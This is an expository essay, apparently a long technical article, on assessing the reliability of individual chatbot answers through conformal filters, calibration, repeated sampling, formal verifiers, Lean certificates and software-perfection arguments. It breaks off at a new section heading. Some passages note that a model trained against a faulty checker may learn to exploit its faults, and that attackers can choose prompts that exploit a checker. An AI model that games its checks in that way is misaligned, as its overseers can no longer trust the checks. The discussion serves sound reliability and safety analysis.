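Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the shingles vaccine takes two doses. The user wants to know whether this answer is right, but an accuracy rate describes a group of answers, and this answer belongs to many groups. The chatbot might be right on 95% of health questions, 88% of questions about vaccines and 98% of questions whose answer is a small number. All three rates can be correct, and all three apply to the shingles answer. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *reference-class problem*.

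A narrower group, such as questions about vaccine doses, resembles the user's question more than health questions in general do, but testers have fewer labelled answers in it, so they know its error rate less precisely. The narrowest group contains only this answer. Its error rate is either 0 or 100%, and the user wanted to find out which. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem affect every major interpretation of probability, so treating the number as a degree of belief doesn't remove it.

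### Filtering an answer claim by claim

*Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to attach a stated chance of error to a model's outputs. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, extended it to free text by removing doubtful parts of an answer. Their method, *conformal factuality*, starts from a set of calibration questions and treats each one as follows:

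1. The model answers the question, and a further prompt splits the answer into separate claims, such as a person's birth year and profession.
2. A scoring rule gives each claim a number, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true. One of the best rules had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many of them contained the claim.
3. An oracle marks each claim true or false. Mohri and Hashimoto did this by hand with Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers.
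4. The method records the highest score of any false claim, *r*. A cut-off at *r* removes every false claim from that answer.

The method then picks one threshold from all the recorded values of *r*. For a new question, it scores the claims in the model's answer, drops those at or below the threshold and merges the rest into a text. From GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date and place of birth and a statement about award nominations, but kept claims about his newspaper, books and teaching.

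With 19 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 18th lowest of the 19 values of *r*. The proof that this works needs only *exchangeability*, which means that the 19 calibration questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one prompt distribution meet this condition. The new answer also has a value of *r*, although nobody knows it because nobody has checked the claims. By exchangeability, this value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the 20 values, so the chance that it is one of the lowest 18 is 18/20. Whenever it is, it lies at or below the threshold, and the filter removes every false claim. Therefore

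$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge \tfrac{18}{20} = 0.9.$$

For *n* calibration questions and an allowed error of α, the threshold is the value with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 19 questions the strictest possible target is 95%, and a target of 99% needs at least 99 questions. The guarantee holds for any model and any scoring rule, even one that assigns random scores, but with random scores the filter would have to drop far more true claims.

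The 90% is an average over both the calibration questions and the new question. For any particular set of 19 calibration questions, the filter has a fixed success rate, which may be higher or lower than 90%. The ranks imply that about one calibration set in twelve gives a filter with a true rate below 80%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Anyone who needs the rate of a particular filter can estimate it by testing the filter on fresh questions and computing a confidence interval.

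On average, the filter closely matched its targets. About a quarter of GPT-4's unfiltered biographies had no false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of the claims.

### When an average hides a group

A filter can meet a 90% guarantee by always succeeding on 90% of the questions and always failing on the other 10%. Someone who asks only questions from that 10% would get a false claim every time, and the guarantee would still be true.

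*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found a milder version of this in biographies of 8,516 people. For people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers, the original filter failed more often than its target allowed, and the model had probably seen less text about them. The paper also points out that, without strong assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee the rate for every individual question only if its answers are uninformative.

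The simplest way to get a guarantee for each of a limited number of groups is to calibrate each group separately. This works because the argument from ranks holds within any group whose questions are exchangeable. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calibrates groups separately and also changes the scoring. Three models estimate the probability that each claim is true. In outline, the filter takes the claims from most to least probable and multiplies their probabilities, stopping before the product falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would keep claims at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, whose product is 0.91, and drop a fourth at 0.92, which would lower the product to 0.84.

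They compared three filters on medical questions, with a target of 80% and questions grouped by the risk of false claims:

| | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions: no false claim left | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Low risk | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Medium risk | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| High risk | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| Claims kept, all questions | 6% | 56% | 71% |

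The original filter met its target overall but missed it by seven points on the questions where errors were most likely. It also kept only 6% of the claims, far fewer than in Mohri and Hashimoto's own tests, so the share of claims that must be removed to get the guarantee varies greatly with the data and the scores.

Guarantees within groups reduce the reference-class problem but don't solve it. Someone still has to choose the groups, and a question can belong to several. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a question concerns a child or a rare disease, define 1,024 combinations. A 90% target requires at least nine labelled answers for each combination, or more than 9,000 in total. Even then, the rate for each combination is an average over different questions.

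### When conditions change after calibration

Exchangeability fails if the new questions or their answers come from a different source than the calibration examples. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated filters on claims written by GPT-4 and used them on answers from smaller open models. The share of answers without a false claim could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. This share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Putting enough similar falsehoods into the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but the filter then returned many more empty answers.

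Even a change of settings can invalidate the guarantee. For multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction returns a set of options that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models in twelve configurations, which differed in temperature and in the numerical precision of the weights. They fixed one configuration for use. The sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time when they also calibrated in that configuration, but 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst when they calibrated in the others, although the models and questions were the same.

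The customer-service example from the first section shows how this happens. Suppose calibration at temperature 1 gives a rule that keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1. The set then contains looking up the order (0.637), escalating (0.202) and asking for clarification (0.142). At temperature 0.5, these probabilities become 0.869, 0.087 and 0.043, so only looking up the order remains. If the right action was to ask for clarification, the set no longer contains it. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to compute a threshold for each configuration and use the most lenient one. This protects users in every calibrated configuration, but makes the sets larger.

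Other work adjusts for changes in the questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. On an exam covering many subjects, it came closer to its targets than the standard method did. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate each question's type, and its guarantee depends on the quality of those estimates.

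Reweighting helps only partly, and the weights are estimates. Noh and colleagues set a target of 80%, calibrated their filter on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. The filter reached 68%, 65% and 77% in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups. After reweighting, it reached 76%, 84% and 75%, so two of the three groups were still below the target.

### Calibrated confidence and correct answers

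Cherian and colleagues also tried varying the target probability that an answer contains no false claim. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need the shingles vaccine, filtering the answer to meet a 90% target removed nearly all of it, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. Their method reports the lower figure to the user. These figures are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that about 63% of the answers marked 63% contain no false claim.

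Calibrated confidence doesn't show which answers are right, as was the case for the base models in the first section. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, measured both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They asked a model whether Llama-3.1-8B's answers to exam questions were right, and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. Confidence differed from the actual share of right answers by 22 percentage points on average. Training a model on records of eight models' right and wrong answers reduced the gap to about 2 points. Though well calibrated, the trained model still misjudged 18% of the answers.

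Xiao and colleagues also found little sign that models can predict their own mistakes better than other models can. Given only the question, Llama-3-70B was right 77.6% of the time about whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B, another company's model, was right about Llama 78.2% of the time. These figures alone are weak evidence, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well. But when the models also saw Llama's answers, Qwen judged their correctness more accurately than Llama did. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers.

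### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) traces false statements to two causes. The first is the initial training, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. The paper shows that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. Take a test in which half of the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random members of *E*. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If the classifier is wrong on a share *m* of the items, the model generates errors at a rate of at least

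$$2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

This is partly because the classifier accepts only statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. If it accepts a tenth of all the errors, those errors together make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training text gives them. It measures poor calibration, and initial training tends to make it small.

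Birthdays illustrate the result because they follow no pattern and each has 364 wrong alternatives. A model can't work out a birthday it never saw, and the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model with only this initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

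The bound doesn't make errors inevitable. A system that looks up a fixed list of answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes a false statement. It avoids the bound because its output doesn't match the distribution of ordinary text.

The second cause is grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right improves the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then gains by answering only if

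$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t.$$

With *t* at 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and answering with 80% confidence has an expected score of −1.

The argument about initial training is a theorem, but it covers models before the further training that popular chatbots receive. The argument about grading applies to that later training. It proves that guessing is the best strategy on tests graded this way, so the tests are a plausible cause of chatbots' errors, but it doesn't measure how many errors they cause.

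### What abstaining buys and costs

A model that always abstains makes no errors, so a low error rate means little without the share of questions answered. Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as correct by convention. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a filter returns nothing for 60, a correct answer for 30 and an answer with a false claim for 10. The filter meets a 90% target, but a quarter of the 40 answers that users receive contain a false claim.

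Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often the filter returned anything and whether enough remained to answer the question. At high targets, many outputs were empty. In an example from Mohri and Hashimoto's results, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit *i* and got one of them wrong. The filter removed the wrong step and left a true equation with that term still unevaluated, so the user got no final answer. Removing a step from a longer argument can also leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by extending the method to claims that depend on each other. Losing true claims can even be dangerous, for example when an answer about a drug contains no false claims but omits a true warning.

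Better confidence scores let a model answer more questions at the same error rate. With errors limited to 5% of the questions answered, Xiao and colleagues' trained model gained 30% in coverage (the share of questions answered) over Llama-3-70B's own confidence. How much coverage to give up for fewer errors depends on the use. Someone collecting holiday ideas may accept a higher risk of error to get an answer than a doctor checking a dose would.

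### Asking the same question again

People often check an answer by running the same prompt several times. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, say that this makes errors exponentially rarer. If one run is right with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the probability that all *N* are wrong is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

If each run independently has a probability *p* = 0.7 of being right, the chance that all five runs are wrong is about 0.24%. To pick out a right answer, a second model judges each answer repeatedly, and the majority vote decides whether to accept it. If the judge wrongly accepts a bad answer 25% of the time, independently on each vote, taking the majority of 17 votes reduces the chance of accepting it to about 1.2%.

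Repeated runs of one prompt can reasonably be treated as independent when the decoder draws fresh random numbers each time. (Greedy runs differ only through rounding effects, so repeating them adds almost no information.) But *p* is then specific to that prompt, and users know at best an average over many prompts. Suppose a model is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the other 10%. Using the average of 0.9 in the formula suggests that five runs will all be wrong on one question in 100,000, when they will actually all be wrong on one in ten.

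A majority vote can also reduce accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority answer is right only 32% of the time with five runs and about 2% of the time with 101 runs.

Kalai and colleagues give examples of both scattered and repeated errors. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so comparing the answers would have exposed the guessing. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the right answer is 1. One likely cause is that the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters, and these tokens are the same on every run.

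Judges can also repeat mistakes, because a real judge may accept a particular false statement on every vote. Rautenberg and Schippkus's experiments matched their formulas, but their judge was a program that flipped the correct label at random a quarter of the time, so its errors were independent by construction. Using different models should help more than asking one model repeatedly, since Noh and colleagues found that models differed considerably in which false medical claims they recognized. However, models that learned the same misconception from similar text would still make the same mistake.

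Conformal factuality also uses repeated answers for its scores, but its guarantee doesn't require the errors in those answers to be independent. If a model often repeats a false claim in all five extra answers, the calibration set will contain false claims with high scores, which raise the threshold. If this happens on more than a tenth of the questions, a filter with a 90% target must drop nearly every claim.

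Repeating a prompt is much more useful when a program can check each answer, as trial division can check whether a number is prime. Only one of the *N* answers then needs to be right, even if the model often repeats a wrong one. The formula gives the chance that none is right, provided that *p* for that prompt is above zero.

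## Checking each answer with a program that may be faultless

A checker lets people rely on a particular answer from a model without knowing how often the model is right. A mathematics competition on Lean Reservoir, an index of software for the Lean proof checker, is a simple example. Each question gives two laws about an operation ∘, which combines any two elements of a set into one, and asks whether the first implies the second. In the first stage, models only had to answer yes or no. In the second, every answer must come with a certificate, which a program accepts or rejects.

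Suppose the first law is $x = x \circ y$ for all *x* and *y*, and the second is $x = x \circ x$ for all *x*. The first implies the second because we can choose *y* equal to *x*. The second does not imply the first. For a counterexample, take the set {0, 1} and let $x \circ y$ be the larger of the two numbers. Then $x \circ x$ always equals *x*, but $0 \circ 1$ is 1 rather than 0. A program can confirm this by trying every pair, which makes the answer certain for the two laws as stated.

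The same approach works outside mathematics. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that searches for protocols, the rules by which several computers agree on a decision even if some of them crash. The search doesn't guarantee that a protocol is correct, so a checker runs each proposed protocol from every combination of starting states, with every pattern of lost messages that a set number of crashes could cause. The system returns only a protocol that passes every case. This is a proof by exhaustion, so it covers only the numbers of computers and crashes that the checker tried.

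### A disproof accepted on its certificate

Some proofs concern objects too large for any program to examine case by case. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from one corner to another. A cube has six facets and a diameter of 3. In the early days of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under given limits, Hirsch asked whether the diameter of a *d*-dimensional polytope with *n* facets is always at most *n* − *d*. For a cube, this limit is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. Mathematicians then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a weaker claim that the diameter is at most some fixed polynomial in *n* and *d*.

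The mathematician Gil Kalai recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that he ran an open online collaboration in 2010 to try to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, which constructs polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any fixed power of the number of facets. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts wrote "I have not looked at the proof" in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but she believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

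A Lean certificate consists of a statement and a proof in Lean's language. The kernel, Lean's small core program, accepts each step of the proof only if the rules of logic allow it, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed before it. In Lean Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a set of test problems, people write the statements beforehand, anyone can submit a proof, and a program alone decides whether it counts. People still have to read the statement to see whether it is the one they meant, but not having to read the proof can save a lot of work. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the company noze, reports that one release of machine-checked results leaves twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

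*A Formal Disproof of Hirsch Conjecture* checked Santos's counterexample differently, using a program that computed the polytope's corners and edges and then its diameter. The researchers proved this program correct in the Coq proof assistant. Nobody could do the same computation for the new result, because its smallest polytope has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, according to an AI model that Huiberts consulted. The kernel can still check the argument, because the proof reasons about the whole family of polytopes without listing their corners.

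The theorem rules out a fast version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, if the algorithm may only move from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. Huiberts points out that real software doesn't work that way, so the result has little practical relevance. The certificate proves the theorem, but it doesn't show how well the theorem describes the software.

### What a self-proving model guarantees

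Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, give a general theory of models that prove their answers. A *self-proving model* answers a question and then has to convince a *verifier*, a checker that may ask it further questions. People write the verifier by hand for one kind of task and prove two properties of it. *Completeness* means that an ideal prover could get the verifier to accept the right answer to every question. *Soundness* means that

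$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ as the answer to } x] \le s \quad\text{for every question } x \text{ and every wrong answer } y.$$

The number *s* is the *soundness error*. The limit holds for any prover, including one that has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the verifier works.

For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 can answer 53 and add that 53 = 1 × 212 − 1 × 159. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, which is 53, so none is larger. This verifier uses no randomness and never accepts a wrong answer, so *s* is 0.

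Other verifiers use randomness to reduce computation. Suppose a model gives a table *C* as the product of two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*. The verifier can draw a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying the tables. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ for at least half of the possible columns. After 20 draws, the chance of accepting a wrong table is at most about one in a million. Unlike a learned judge's votes, these draws are independent, because the verifier makes each one afresh after the model has given its final answer.

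Whether the model will produce an acceptable proof remains a matter of frequency. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if

$$\Pr_{x \sim \pi,\; y}[V \text{ accepts } y] \ge \beta,$$

where π is the prompt distribution. Since at most a share *s* of the answers can be both wrong and accepted, such a model is right at least β − *s* of the time. In an experiment with greatest common divisors, Amit and colleagues trained a model that gave an acceptable answer and proof 96% of the time. In the other 4% of cases the user gets a rejection, which doesn't show that the answer was wrong, because a model can give a right answer with a faulty proof.

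Even if soundness guarantees that a verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer, most of the answers it accepts could be wrong when the model is rarely right. Suppose *s* is 1%, and on some hard questions a model gives a right answer with a good proof once in 1,000 attempts. Out of 100,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 100 right answers and could accept up to 999 wrong ones, so 91% of the accepted answers could be wrong. Someone who keeps asking until the verifier accepts therefore needs a much smaller *s*, which more random draws can provide.

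Developers can also train a model by rewarding the answers that a verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues proposed this method, and a variant is now common for large models. Developers can use the same verifier to judge the trained model if the verifier has a soundness error of zero, despite the apparent conflict with De Millo and colleagues' demand for independence. Such a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so the model has no mistakes of that kind to exploit.

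The theory covers a very wide range of problems, but it requires an exact mathematical definition of the right answer. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider tasks that also depend on human judgment, such as checking every passage of a long legal contract. They cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind can cover all such tasks. If a single wrong judgment could change the result, the verifier would have to repeat every judgment. Spot checks can work when a few wrong judgments could not change the result. For example, if the result can change only when more than 5% of the judgments are wrong, checking 90 at random has a 99% chance of finding a wrong one in any such case. Chen and colleagues' method also requires the model to commit to its record of the judgments before the checks begin.

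The person making the spot checks may also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

### Checking parts of a larger system

Few requests to a chatbot have a complete formal specification, but programs can check some of the steps between the model and the user. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies such checks to AI agents that take actions on a computer. The agent can only propose an action, such as deleting a file. A small program checks the proposed action against rules about what must be true before and after it, much like the precondition and postcondition of the division program. The program carries out the action only if it passes.

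In a test on an isolated file system, this method blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had planted, short of the 95% target. A list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28%. The method blocked no legitimate deletions. The logs showed that the proofs for the unsafe actions that got through were valid, but the rules lacked the conditions needed to forbid those actions.

Some of Koomullil's other certificates also rely on a model's judgments. For example, a model may judge whether the sources behind a medical answer support or contradict each of its claims. Lean can then prove that, given those judgments, the supported claims carry exactly 82.3% of the total weight, but this proof can't correct a judgment based on a misread drug label. Each certificate lists the judgments it relies on, so a hospital could refuse a certificate that relies on a model it doesn't trust.

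### Perfection and correctness

In September 2026, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The remaining doubt is partly about Lean itself, since people have found faults in it this year. Proving the checker correct doesn't remove this doubt entirely, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a sound prover cannot prove its own soundness, so each such proof relies on a stronger system. For example, *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes how a stronger version of HOL Light, another proof checker, was used to prove that HOL Light's kernel of about 400 lines was sound.

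Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, proposed assigning a probability to the claim that a program has no faults. Rushby calls such a program *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail. Perfection is stronger than correctness because the written requirements must also be right. The radars at Thule were correct but not perfect. Engineers usually restrict the claim to serious failures, so a program can be perfect even if its menus contain spelling mistakes.

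The probability of perfection gives a limit on the probability of failure. A program is either perfect or imperfect, so

$$P(\text{fails}) = P(\text{fails} \mid \text{perfect})\,P(\text{perfect}) + P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect})\,P(\text{imperfect}).$$

The first term is zero because a perfect program never fails. In the second, the probability that an imperfect program fails on a given request is at most 1. Therefore

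$$P(\text{fails}) \le P(\text{imperfect}).$$

This limit is most useful for a program that will run very many times. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) considers a critical system in a million cars that together make three billion trips over ten years. Even if the system fails an average of once per billion trips, a rate too low for any feasible test to confirm, the chance of no failures in all those trips is only 5%. But someone who is 99% sure that the system is perfect can be at least 99% sure that it won't fail, however many trips the cars make.

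However, being 99% sure that a program is perfect gives no information about how often it would fail if it did have a fault. Bertolino and Strigini mention the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test can expose a fault like that, so testing remains useful even after someone has proved a program correct.

### A complex program with a simple backup

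Engineers often pair a complex program with a much simpler backup. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes such a pair at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. The main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was fault-free. Regulators required that the main system fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The second system is hard-wired and far simpler. Either one can shut down the reactor, so a dangerous failure requires both to fail on the same demand.

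Multiplying the two failure rates gives the failure rate of the pair only if the failures are independent. Some demands are harder than others, so a demand on which one system fails is more likely to make the other fail too. If two systems each fail on one demand in 1,000, multiplying gives a rate of one in a million, but if they always fail on the same demands, the pair fails on one in 1,000.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that the simple system is imperfect instead of its failure rate. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

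$$P(\text{A and B both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B,$$

where $p_A$ is the probability that A fails on a random demand and $p_B$ is the probability that B is imperfect. Multiplying is justified here because B was already perfect or imperfect before the demand arrived. A difficult demand can make A more likely to fail, but it can't introduce a fault into B. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B is imperfect with a probability of 1 in 100, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

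That figure is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% probability that B is perfect, in which case the pair never fails. Otherwise, the pair may fail as often as once in 1,000 demands. A user of this system may therefore see a failure rate very different from one in 100,000.

The derivation also treats $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known, although people can only estimate them. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) describes a cautious way to allow for this: multiply the upper limits on the two probabilities, and add together the doubts about each limit. Someone who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is at most 1 in 1,000, and 95% confident that $p_B$ is at most 1 in 100, can be at least 90% confident that $p_A \times p_B$ is at most 1 in 100,000.

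### When the checker is a model, or the user an attacker

A can be a language model, and B a checker that rejects wrong answers. The pair fails only when the model gives a wrong answer and the checker accepts it. With the same figures, this happens at most once in 100,000 requests. The formula doesn't count any right answers the checker rejects. The argument requires a checker simple enough that people can seriously believe it has no faults. Trial division and the verifier for greatest common divisors are both simple enough. Lean's kernel is a more complicated candidate.

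A second language model acting as a judge is expected to make mistakes, so its probability of imperfection is practically 1. Multiplying the first model's failure rate by this probability leaves the rate practically unchanged. The judge may still catch many errors, but showing how many requires measuring how often both models are wrong together.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives odd examples of such mistakes. In one, a model with no special training as a verifier graded a solution to a counting problem whose answer is 48. It marked the solution's answer of 54 as incorrect, but its explanation supported the wrong answer. Training can make judges better, and *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies when a learned verifier can have a proved guarantee. In the stronger version of this guarantee, for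 most problems from a given distribution, the verifier accepts no faulty reasoning, whatever its source. This is much stronger than a guarantee of average accuracy, but unlike soundness, it doesn't cover every problem.

The other condition is that $p_A$ is a failure rate over the demands that actually occur. An attacker can raise $p_A$ to 1 by sending only prompts on which the model fails. An attacker who also knows of a fault in the checker can choose prompts that exploit it, and then the independence argument fails as well. The simpler inequality still holds, because a perfect checker never accepts a wrong answer, whoever chose the prompt. Under attack, the limit in the example therefore rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

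Training can have a similar effect without an attacker, because a model rewarded for passing a faulty checker may learn to exploit the fault. The model then fails more often when the checker is faulty, so multiplying the two figures can understate the risk. To multiply them correctly, developers would need to know the model's failure rate given that the checker has a fault. Otherwise they have only the limit of 1 in 100. A faultless checker is therefore much more valuable than one whose faults are rare in ordinary use, since training or an attacker may find those faults.

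### Where the probability of imperfection comes from

A particular checker either has a fault or doesn't, so a "1 in 100" chance of a fault needs an interpretation. It can be an assessor's degree of belief, or it can be a frequency, meaning the share of imperfect programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same task using the same methods. Zhao and colleagues use the second interpretation to learn from earlier products of the same development process. But people can observe only that an earlier product has run for years without failing, which doesn't prove that it is perfect.

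Bertolino and Strigini found claims of perfection plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold in a few lines of code. Even then, they thought there were usually too few similar programs for a statistical estimate, and that nobody was collecting the relevant statistics.

Testing a checker provides limited evidence that it is perfect. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how often the assessor believes an imperfect checker would fail, and the tests don't establish that belief. Suppose an assessor starts out 50% sure that a checker is perfect and believes that, if it isn't, it fails once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 uses without a failure, Bayes' rule raises the probability of perfection to 95%. If the assessor instead believes that an imperfect checker would fail once in a million uses, the same evidence raises the probability only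 to 50.1%.

In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) looked for conclusions that require fewer beliefs from assessors. They asked assessors only for a probability of perfection and one further figure about the likely failure rate, then assumed the least favourable beliefs consistent with those answers. They considered the result too cautious to be of much practical use. To get a stronger result, they asked assessors to rule out some of the remaining possibilities before seeing the test results. They did not claim that the numbers in their examples were realistic.

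It is therefore fair to complain that the number is subjective, and Rushby himself calls it a subjective probability. He suggests that, with enough care, an assessor could put the chance that a verification system had wrongly accepted a proof at 1 in 100,000 or less. He considers it much more likely that people wrote the wrong formal specification or that the verification left something out, and allows about 1 in 10,000 for each.

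The record of proof checkers only partly supports Rushby's figure. He acknowledges that all the major verification systems have had flaws, so the share of complete systems that were perfect from the start may be close to zero. He knew of no false result that had gone into wider use, but in 2009 people mostly submitted proofs they believed were correct. AI systems can now produce proofs in large numbers, and searching for anything the checker will accept tests it much more severely than honest use does.

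The case for a low probability of imperfection is strongest when the kernel is small, many people have examined it, and a second, separately written kernel checks the same proof. A false proof then passes only if both kernels accept it. But one cannot simply multiply the kernels' probabilities of imperfection, because two teams that implement the same logic may misunderstand it in the same way.

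## From a request in ordinary language to a formal specification

Even a perfect checker accepts any program that meets its specification. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. As Amster, Baker and colleagues point out in *claimcheck* (2026), a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

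### Too weak, too strong, or about the wrong thing

For an input *x*, write *A*(*x*) for the set of outputs that the person making the request would accept, and *S*(*x*) for the set that the specification allows. The specification matches the request if the two sets are the same for every input. It is *too weak* if *S*(*x*) contains an output that the person would not accept, and *too strong* if it leaves out one that they would. A specification that does both may be about the wrong thing altogether. For the list 3, 1, 3, five attempts at "sort this list" compare as follows:

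| The specification requires | Outputs it allows | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| No item is smaller than the one before it | 1, 3, 3, but also 5, 8 and the empty list | Too weak |
| The same, and the output contains the same values as the input | 1, 3, 3, but also 1, 3 and 1, 1, 3 | Too weak |
| Each value appears as often as in the input, and each item is larger than the one before it | None | Too strong |
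| Each value appears as often as in the input, and no item is larger than the one before it | 3, 3, 1 | Wrong order |
| Each value appears as often as in the input, and no item is smaller than the one before it | 1, 3, 3 | None |

A specification whose only fault is that it is too strong does limited harm. It rules out some good programs, but any program that meets it is acceptable. If no program can meet it, as in the third row, the failed proofs give people a reason to recheck it. When a specification is too weak, people get no such warning, because the proof succeeds. Amster and colleagues use 182 examples in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In each example, the verifier accepts the program even though the formal specification disagrees with the English request.

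A precondition can also make a specification too weak. If the last row applied only to lists without repeated values, for example, it would not cover the list 3, 1, 3.

### Why no proof can show that the two match

Lahiri (2024) argues in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can ensure that a specification captures what the user meant, because the specification is formal and the request is not. A proof derives formal statements from other formal statements by fixed rules. "Sort this list" is an English sentence, so it can be neither a premise nor a conclusion of such a proof. Someone could write a second formal specification of the request and prove that the two are equivalent, but that proof would not show that either one matches the request. This is an instance of Smith's gap between the model and the world.

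The wording of a request may also leave open what the person wants. Removing the duplicates from 1, 2, 2, 3 could mean producing 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3. In one of Lahiri's examples, the task meant the second, but GPT-4 wrote a specification for the first. The wording alone could not have settled which was meant, but one example of an input with its intended output would have.

### Testing a specification with examples

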